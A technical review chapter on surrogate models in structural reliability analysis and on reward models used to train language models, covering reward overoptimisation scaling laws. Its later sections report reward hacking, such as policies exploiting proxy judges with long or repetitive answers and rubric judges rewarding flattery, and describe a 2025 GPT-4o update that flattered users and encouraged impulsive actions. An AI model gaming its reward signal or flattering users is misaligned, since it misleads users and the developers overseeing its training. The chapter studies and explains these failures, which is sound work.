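The last row of the Kriging table shows that, at points far from the only full-model run, the surrogate predicts a g of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. This gives a U of 2.67, so AK-MCS treats the whole area as safe without running the full model there, whatever the true values of g are.

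This danger is greater when failures are rare, because most runs give values of g well above zero. For a linear failure function with normally distributed inputs, the average of g divided by its standard deviation is the reliability index, which is 3.7 for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. In that case, a surrogate with the correct average and standard deviation would have a U of 3.7 at points far from its runs, which is well above the threshold.

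Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how often methods miss failure regions. The methods shared the same surrogate, pool, initial runs and stopping rule, and differed in how they chose new runs. One test problem had 20 normally distributed inputs, of which only two, u₁ and u₂, affected failure. It had four separate failure regions:

| Failure region | Probability | Estimate if only this region is missed |
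|---|---|---|
| u₁ above 3 | 13.5 in 10,000 | 62% of the true value |
| u₁ below −3 | 13.5 in 10,000 | 62% |
| u₂ above 3.25 | 5.8 in 10,000 | 84% |
| u₂ below −3.5 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 93% |

The 21 initial runs had a 7% chance of including any failure and a 0.5% chance of including one from the rarest region. Finding the failures therefore depended almost entirely on how the method chose later runs.

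On this problem and two versions of the four-branch problem, AK-MCS usually ran the full model near every failure region, but it missed one in 5 of 60 analyses. A method that replaced the pool with a gradient-based search did much worse. In 59 of 60 analyses, its estimate for at least one region was less than half the true probability, probably because the search kept returning to the most prominent region.

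Yeh classified 1,660 analyses across all methods, including some that chose several runs at a time, and a version of the problem with 100 inputs. In 198 of them, the surrogate badly underestimated at least one region, and all 198 gave a total failure probability that was too low. Underestimating a region removes failures from the count, and in these analyses the surrogate never overestimated the other regions by enough to make up for it.

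Of the 198 analyses, 181 used up their budget of runs without meeting the stopping rule, which required an estimated error of at most 2%. An analyst would at least have known that those surrogates were unfinished. The other 17 met the rule, but their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value. These 17, four of which used AK-MCS, made up 3.5% of the 487 analyses that met the rule.

These figures do not give a failure rate for the original AK-MCS, because Yeh used an error-based stopping rule instead of requiring every U to reach 2. But both rules depend on the surrogate's standard deviations, so both can miss a region where those deviations are too small. The test problems were also designed to have separate failure regions, and how often engineers meet such regions in practice is unknown.

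A related error can occur even when there appears to be only one most likely failure point. Yeh tested a 23-bar truss with a failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000, giving each method 200 full-model runs. Three optimisers searched for inputs that were likely to occur and whose sign the surrogate was likely to get wrong. The optimiser that most reliably found the best-scoring input had a median estimate of 31% of the true failure probability, while the other two reached 73% and 92%. The optimisers had put most of their runs close to the most likely failure point, so the surrogate still classified much of the remaining failure region as safe. AK-MCS spread its runs further along the boundary, and its median estimate was within 1% of the true value. Yeh noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, although two follow-up analyses supported it.

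### Ways to find missed regions

Some recent methods improve the surrogate near the boundary. *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) first fits a polynomial to the whole input space. It then runs the full model at selected inputs in a buffer zone, where the predicted g is close to zero, and fits a second polynomial to those results. This local polynomial replaces the global one inside the zone, and the process can repeat with a narrower zone. In the paper's tests, the first round already improved the failure probability estimate considerably.

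A local polynomial can follow the boundary more closely than one fitted to the entire space. However, the global surrogate determines where the buffer zone is. If it predicts a large positive g in a region that fails, that region lies outside the zone and the local surrogate never corrects it. Gaymann and colleagues report biased estimates when the first zone is too small to contain the whole boundary. They set the zone's width from the largest errors at nearby runs, with an optional safety factor, but those errors give little information about the surrogate's error where there are no runs.

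Other methods change the pool. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the Monte Carlo pool with one drawn by another sampling method, to handle several failure regions and failure probabilities of around 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. A pool with more inputs from the tails lets the algorithm choose to run the full model on them, but it will still skip those with a large U.

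A check therefore needs information from outside the surrogate. Yeh recommends choosing runs from a pool by default and checking whether they cover the different failure regions, or testing the surrogate on independent runs, but the study did not try these checks. With inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use, an analyst would need about 13,000 full-model runs to have a 95% chance of hitting the region where u₂ is below −3.5.

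Sampling from the tails can take far fewer runs. If u₁ and u₂ were the only inputs, every failure would lie more than 3 from the centre, where only 1.1% of random inputs fall. The rarest failure region would make up about 2% of those inputs, so about 140 runs there would have the same 95% chance of hitting it. Minini and Wasem's even design applies a similar idea to the initial runs. For very rare failures, the region it covers would have to hold more than 99% of the probability, since the remaining 1% could contain every failure.

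This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 20 normally distributed inputs, about 98% of random draws are more than 3 standard deviations from the centre, so sampling beyond that distance is hardly better than sampling at random. Engineers then need to know something about the structure. If they can list the ways it might fail, they can place an initial run near each and check the surrogate's estimate for each separately.

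## Structural reliability: correcting the surrogate's estimate with full-model runs

Active learning uses full-model runs to improve the surrogate, then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate alone. Engineers can also use some of the runs to correct that estimate. Even a poor surrogate can then lead to the right failure probability, if the runs include the inputs where the surrogate is wrong.

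*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) shows why a correction may be necessary. In one example, g is zero everywhere, so the system never fails. The surrogate, −1/N, approaches g as N grows but is always negative, so the estimated failure probability is 100%. In another example, g is −1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. Polynomial surrogates oscillate around zero in the second half, so the estimate stays near 75% instead of 50%, even as the root-mean-square error shrinks towards zero.

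Both examples depend on g being exactly zero over a wide range of inputs. If g only crosses zero, the estimate converges to the true value as the surrogate's average error shrinks. But the error may have to be extremely small when failures are rare. The surrogate that missed every failure in the earlier example, where g = 3.5 − x, had a root-mean-square error of only 0.005.

### Running the full model near the boundary

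Li and Xiu proposed a hybrid method. The analyst draws a large random sample from the conditions of use, runs the surrogate on each input, and chooses a positive number γ. An output above γ counts as a success and one below −γ as a failure. For outputs between −γ and γ, the analyst runs the full model and uses its output instead.

A short argument shows how large γ must be to keep the error in the failure probability below a tolerance ε:

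1. Outside the band, the surrogate gives the wrong sign only if its error is larger than γ. If its output is above γ and the true g is negative, for example, the two differ by more than γ.
2. The error in the failure probability is therefore at most P(|error| > γ).
3. Let e_k be the surrogate's error norm, which is the average of |error|^k, raised to the power 1/k. With k = 2, this is the root-mean-square error. Inputs with an error above γ each add at least γ^k to the average, so e_k^k ≥ γ^k × P(|error| > γ). This is Markov's inequality.
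4. It follows that P(|error| > γ) ≤ (e_k/γ)^k. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives γ = e_k/ε^(1/k).

This works for any surrogate with a finite error norm. A less accurate one needs a wider band and more full-model runs.

In the g = 3.5 − x example, the failure probability is 2.3 in 10,000 and the surrogate's mean-square error is 0.000028. A 10% tolerance sets ε to 0.000023, so γ is √(0.000028/0.000023), or about 1.1. The band contains every x above 2.4, which is about 0.8% of the samples. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 430,000 full-model runs for a sampling error of 10%, while the hybrid method needs about 3,500. All the failures lie inside the band, so the surrogate adds no error to the result.

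The bound is cautious. This surrogate's output is just above zero for every failure, so a very narrow band would have caught them all with about 100 full-model runs. For the surrogate that overstates g by 0.3 everywhere, the bound is almost useless, because a root-mean-square error of 0.3 gives a γ of 62, which puts every sample inside the band. But if the analyst knows that the error never exceeds 0.3, a γ of 0.3 is enough, and only about 90 of the 430,000 samples need a full-model run. A limit on the largest error is therefore much more useful here than the average error.

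### When the error is unknown

Li and Xiu note that analysts rarely know how accurate a surrogate is, so they also give an iterative version that does not need γ. It sorts the samples by how close the surrogate's output is to zero, runs the full model on the closest 100, corrects the estimate, and moves on to the next 100. In their examples, it stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. If it never stopped early, it would run the full model on every sample, as plain Monte Carlo does.

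One test of this method used a simple decay equation with a failure probability of 0.0036 and a million samples. With an 11th-degree polynomial as the surrogate, 300 full-model runs gave exactly the Monte Carlo estimate. With a fifth-degree polynomial, the method stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the failure probability. A batch of full-model runs that leaves the estimate unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is right about the remaining samples.

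A change to the g = 3.5 − x example shows how this can happen. The original surrogate stays just above zero beyond 3.5, so the failures come first in the sorted list and the method finds them within a few batches. Suppose the surrogate returns 1 for every x above 3.5. The first 100 samples now lie just below 3.5, where the surrogate is correct, so the estimate does not change and the method stops with a failure probability of zero. The root-mean-square error of this surrogate is still only 0.019. If the analyst knew that figure, the bound would give a γ of about 4 and require full-model runs on 70% of the samples, which would find the failures but take a lot of computation.

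The band method loses its guarantee if the analyst has only an estimate of the error norm. If the test set contains no x above 3.5, as is likely with 1,000 random inputs, the measured error is zero, so γ is also zero and the analyst does not check any of the surrogate's results with the full model. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) has a similar weakness. It certifies a planned path if the surrogate shows a safety margin at least as large as the surrogate's greatest possible error. For polynomial surrogates, theory gives a bound on that error if the true function is smooth enough. For kernel-based surrogates, the paper suggests estimating the bound from a separate validation set, which may miss the inputs where the error is largest.

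Other researchers have reduced the number of full-model runs. Li and Stinis divide the input space into cells and fit a simple polynomial in each, so the iterative method starts from a better surrogate. Gaymann and colleagues replace the global surrogate with a local one near the boundary. In one example, they reduced the error from 6.8% to 1.6% with 11 full-model runs in total.

### Importance sampling

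The hybrid method draws its samples from the conditions of use, so very few of them are failures. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution that produces failures more often, then gives each failure a weight to make up for this. If f is the probability density of the inputs in use and h is the density that the analyst samples from, the estimate is:

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/h(x) over the samples that fail

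A failing input that is 100 times as common under h counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as h is above zero wherever the system can fail.

For g = 3.5 − x, the analyst could move the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 3.5. Half of the samples then fail. A failure at x = 3.5 has a weight of 0.0022, and one at x = 4 has 0.0004. About 400 full-model runs give a sampling error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo needs 430,000 for the same error.

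The ideal h would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every failure would then have the same weight, p, and the sampling error would be zero. An analyst would need to know p and the whole failure region to build this distribution exactly, but can use a surrogate to approximate it.

### Letting the surrogate choose the samples

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, use a Kriging surrogate, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation at each input x. From these they calculate π(x), the probability that the true g is negative at x. The average of π over the conditions of use is the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability, p_s. Calculating p_s takes no full-model runs beyond those used to build the surrogate.

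They then draw new samples with density h(x) = π(x)f(x)/p_s, so inputs that are both common in use and likely to fail come up most often. They run the full model on these samples and calculate a correction factor C:

p = p_s × C, where C is the average of I(x)/π(x) over the new samples

I(x) is 1 if the full model predicts failure at x and 0 if it does not. C is below 1 when the surrogate overestimates the failure probability and above 1 when it underestimates it.

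The result is unbiased because π cancels out. The average of I/π under h is the integral of (I/π) × (πf/p_s), which equals 1/p_s times the integral of I × f, or p/p_s. Multiplying by p_s gives p, however inaccurate the surrogate is, provided π is above zero wherever the system fails. The two factors are estimated from independent samples, so the product of their estimates is also unbiased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, makes a similar correction but adds the surrogate's average error instead of multiplying by a factor.

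Dubourg and colleagues build the surrogate in rounds. In each round they draw about 10,000 inputs from the current h, group them into clusters, and run the full model at the centre of each cluster. They estimate C by leaving out each run in turn and predicting its result from the others. They stop when the estimate is roughly 1, or after 1,000 runs on difficult problems.

They tested the method on a sum of independent random variables, with failure when the sum exceeds a limit:

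| Number of random variables | 2 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate (per 1,000) | 4.78 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Full-model runs for Monte Carlo | 522,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Surrogate's probability (per 1,000) | 5.03 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Correction factor | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Corrected estimate (per 1,000) | 5.03 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| Full-model runs for the new method | 112 | 1,800 | 2,700 |

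With 100 variables, the new method reached about the same sampling error as Monte Carlo with less than 0.2% as many runs. The correction also brought the estimate closer to the Monte Carlo value. With two variables, the estimate was 5% above the Monte Carlo value. That gap is about twice their combined sampling error and could be due to chance.

A more realistic test involved a curved shell roof that might buckle, with 93 random variables describing its shape, thickness and material. The surrogate gave a failure probability of 2.06 in 10,000. A correction factor of 0.641 reduced this to 1.32 in 10,000, so the surrogate's estimate was about 56% above the corrected figure. Subset simulation on the full model gave 1.27 in 10,000. The reduction in runs was much smaller here, from 20,000 for subset simulation to roughly 10,000, with a similar sampling error of 12% to 14%.

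In *A physics and data co-driven surrogate modeling method*, Xian and Wang (2023) apply a similar correction to problems with about 1,000 random variables, which is too many for ordinary Kriging. Their surrogate is a simplified physical model. They fit a Gaussian process to predict this model's error from its single output, so the number of inputs matters much less.

### Failure regions that get almost no samples

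An unbiased estimate can still be too low almost every time. Suppose the system in the g = 3.5 − x example also fails when x is below −3.5, which doubles the failure probability to 4.7 in 10,000. An analyst who does not know this still draws samples from a bell curve centred on 3.5. Only about one sample in 780 billion will fall below −3.5, with an average weight of about 180 million. These rare samples keep the estimate correct on average, but an analyst who takes 400 samples will almost certainly see none of them and get an estimate near 2.3 in 10,000, with a reported error of about 10%.

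*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. The input is normally distributed with a failure region in each tail, and the samples are centred on the edge of one region. Unless the number of samples is enormous, the estimate settles on the probability of that region alone. This can happen even when the other region is more likely. The error calculated from the samples also stays small, so the usual check doesn't reveal the problem.

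Metamodel-based importance sampling has the same weakness. If the structure fails in a region where Kriging predicts a g six standard deviations above zero, π there is about one in a billion, so the method will almost never sample that region and the correction factor will look close to 1. The estimate from left-out runs does not help, because none of the runs is in that region either. The method can handle several failure regions if the surrogate has found them. The shell roof had four most likely ways to fail, and the estimate agreed with subset simulation.

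One remedy is to search more widely before choosing h. Liu, Cao and Cheung (2020), in *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis*, convert the inputs to standard normal variables and spread up to 10,000 candidates evenly over a box from −5 to 5 in each variable. They run the full model on some of these candidates, favouring ones near the predicted boundary and far from earlier runs. They then centre their sampling distributions on the failure regions they find. Like sampling from the tails, this works best with few inputs. With 20, a typical candidate in the box is about 13 from the centre, compared with about 4.5 for a typical input in use.

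### Enclosing the failures from outside

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) aim for an upper bound on the failure probability instead of a direct estimate. Their method, Deep-PrAE, looks for a region that is certain to contain every failure, then estimates the probability of that larger region.

This requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a set of conditions causes failure, making any of them more extreme also causes failure. For example, a beam that breaks under a certain load and wind will also break under a greater load and the same wind. If a run is safe, then all milder conditions are safe too, so no failures can lie in the box of inputs between that run and the origin.

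In the original example, where the system fails only above 3.5, a safe run at 3.4 shows that every x from 0 to 3.4 is safe. If failures occur only at positive x, the failure probability is at most 3.4 in 10,000. A failed run at 3.6 likewise shows that the probability is at least 1.6 in 10,000. Two well-placed runs therefore bound the true value of 2.3 in 10,000 on both sides, without a surrogate.

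With more inputs, the combined boxes have a jagged edge with many corners, and importance sampling needs a separate centre for each important corner. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, and adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The region it classifies as unsafe has a smoother edge and still contains every failure. In a test with one car following another, this reduced the number of centres from 5,644 to 42. The upper bound remains valid even if the network is inaccurate, though it becomes looser.

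Another test problem had two inputs and two most likely failure points, and its failure probability could be as low as 4 in 10²⁴. A common method, which fits a single bell curve to the failures and samples from it, found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from samples produced by the same method, but its bounds contained the true failure probability every time.

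The guarantee depends on monotonicity, which many systems lack. A bridge may resonate at one wind speed and be safe at a higher one, so a safe run at the higher speed would wrongly rule out failure at the lower one. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such cases and describe the car-following problem as only close to monotone.

### Certificates without a known shape

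Recent work tries to provide bounds without assuming a shape for the failure region. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) adds conformal prediction to AK-MCS, because Kriging's standard deviation is reliable only if the Kriging model is right. The method leaves out each full-model run in turn, predicts its result from the others, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. The largest of these ratios determine how much to widen the prediction intervals. The intervals then determine where to run the full model next and give upper and lower limits for the failure probability.

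The guarantee is weaker than those limits suggest. An interval contains the true g with probability at least 1 − 2α, but only on average over inputs and possible sets of runs. With 50 runs, the smallest usable α is about 2%, so the intervals are guaranteed to contain g for only about 96% of inputs on average. If 0.02% of inputs fail, all of them could be among the 4% for which the intervals may miss g. The proof also requires the runs and the new input to be exchangeable, as they would be if all came at random from the same distribution, but active learning chooses runs near the boundary. Jaber and colleagues leave a guarantee for one particular set of runs to future work.

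Bounds can also become too wide to be useful. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities consistent with limited information about the inputs, such as their averages within parts of their range. The bounds were 9.2% and 11.8% when the reference probability was 10%, but 0.09% and 2.7% when it was 0.99%.

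Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) address missed regions more directly in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They draw some samples from a region where a surrogate predicts failures and the rest from the conditions of use. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2, and a region the surrogate missed still gets at least half as many samples as it would in plain Monte Carlo. They add a margin to the weighted average to get an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence, however bad the surrogate is.

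They tested this on a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights. The surrogate's failure region left out some failures. With a million simulations, the upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random sampling. The reference value was about 1.37%.

However, the number of runs needed again depends on how rare the failures are. The margin includes the term 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)), where W is the largest possible weight, 1 − β is the confidence and N is the number of runs. At 95% confidence with half of the samples from each source, this term is about 17/N. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take at least 170,000 full-model runs, even if none of them failed.

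## Reward models: what happens when a language model is trained against a learned judge

A reward model imitates people's choices, and the ground truth it replaces is those people's judgment. When developers train a language model against a reward model, the language model's answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, unlike the loads on a structure, which do not change in response to a surrogate.

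### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and two summaries and chose the better one. The reward model was a language model with an extra output, a single number r for each summary. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B:

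P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the human-written summaries in the data had an average score of zero.

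*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the method to general requests. About 40 contracted labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would.

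### Two ways to maximise the score

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Both OpenAI projects subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that it did so before this training. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the policy gave only the top 1% of its original answers, in their original proportions, its KL divergence would be log 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty keeps the answers varied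 and similar to those that the reward model saw in training.

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If u is an answer's rank among all the policy's possible answers, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, then u is uniform for a single answer, while the best of n has the density nu^(n−1). The average of the logarithm of this density over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence:

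KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ten answers give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

Moderate optimisation works well. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But when Stiennon and colleagues kept optimising a summarisation model against a reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

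### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring this curve precisely takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy reward, which the optimisation was maximising, and the gold reward, which stood in for the ground truth.

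The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

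For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment they ran with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data, because many curves that agree up to 6 nats would differ at 10.

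Optimizing against larger proxies gave better results, and the coefficients changed smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped much more than making four passes over the same ones, which did no better than a single pass. The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

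At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty helps only when the developer sets it to stop the policy near the peak in gold reward. The proxy reward keeps rising past that peak, so the developer has to find the peak with new judgments from the ground truth.

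KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same change in gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### A worked example

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are illustrative. The gold reward is then d − 0.25d²:

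| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers. Any n between 30 and 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum. At d = 4 the gain is gone, and with still more answers the chosen one would on average be worse than one drawn at random.

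Nobody is likely to draw 24 million answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. In the experiments without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

If a better proxy lowered β to 0.125, the gold reward would peak at d = 4 with a gain of 2, so the number of answers that previously wiped out the whole gain would now be the best choice. An amount of optimisation that is safe for one reward model may therefore be far too much for another.

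### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors of an ordinary kind would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Among answers with a proxy reward of s above the average, the expected gold reward is then above its own average by:

s × Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real, so further optimisation never makes the answers worse.

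Since the gold reward did fall, the errors must be of another kind. They could be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the optimised answers are unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would keep making its answers longer after this had stopped helping. They had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Optimisation routinely takes a reward model outside its range, whereas the Crater formula was used outside its range in the Columbia case because the piece of foam happened to be unusually large.

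One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward for a single prompt can rise and fall like this. The gold model also made a mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge.

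As in active learning, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up.

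### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the choice of an answer as a simple selection problem. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, each showing which of two answers has the higher gold reward. The policy must choose an admissible answer while staying within K nats of a starting policy that has no information about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most:

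σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget K and the number of comparisons each set a ceiling, and the lower one applies. The proof treats them separately:

1. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer has the normal distribution's mean and spread. A standard inequality then limits the average gain of any policy within K nats to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
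2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The most it could do is pick the best of the 2pM. The highest of N independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second ceiling, with N = 1 + 2pM.

The second step does not depend on how the developer uses the comparisons, so within this model, improving the reward model cannot raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the ceiling. If the developer compares every pair among √(2M) answers, it learns their full order, and the policy can pick the best admissible one. When both K and the amount of data are large, this policy's gain is at least about 70% of the ceiling. The same holds when the labels contain random errors,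 though it may take more comparisons.

The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so extra comparisons raise it slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%.

The KL budget should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further without any more information about which answers are good. The gain levels off beyond that point in the formula, because the formula gives a limit on what the best policy could achieve. It does not describe the fall that follows when a policy is optimized against a flawed proxy.

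To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

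When the labels were free of noise, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It did about as well when a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. Curves that grow with √M or with M fitted far worse. When random errors changed a third of the labels, the a + b√(log M) curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

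The support for the exact shape is weaker than these figures suggest. A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted nearly as well. The two curves were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and the square-root curve fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fitted curves also include a free constant, a, so the factor of 1.4 does not carry over exactly to the measured rewards. The experimenters chose the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which a developer usually cannot do. The peaks are therefore closer to what a proxy could achieve than to what a developer would get from it. None of these caveats affects the finding that returns on data diminish steeply.

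### When the gold standard is also a surrogate

In both experiments, the gold standard was itself a learned model. The experiments therefore measured how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and any error the two shared counted as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all started from GPT-3 models, which makes shared errors more likely. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model and proxies from different companies' model families, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work. Stiennon and colleagues' results with human labellers support the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall, but do not confirm either formula.

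The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate reward model is better to train against. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on the test comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. Accuracy was a less reliable guide in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of test stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model of 32 billion parameters. But when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, one reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79% accuracy than it did after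 further training had raised its accuracy to 82%.

The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model was another verdict-only judge from the same family, so its ratings could have been biased towards the verdict-only side. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the resulting stories, those from the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated that policy highly. A judge that compares pairs of stories written for the same prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts.

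Developers also have language models judge answers against a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include a preference for long answers and for flattering ones. Training goes wrong when it raises the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

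### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bias of this kind reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

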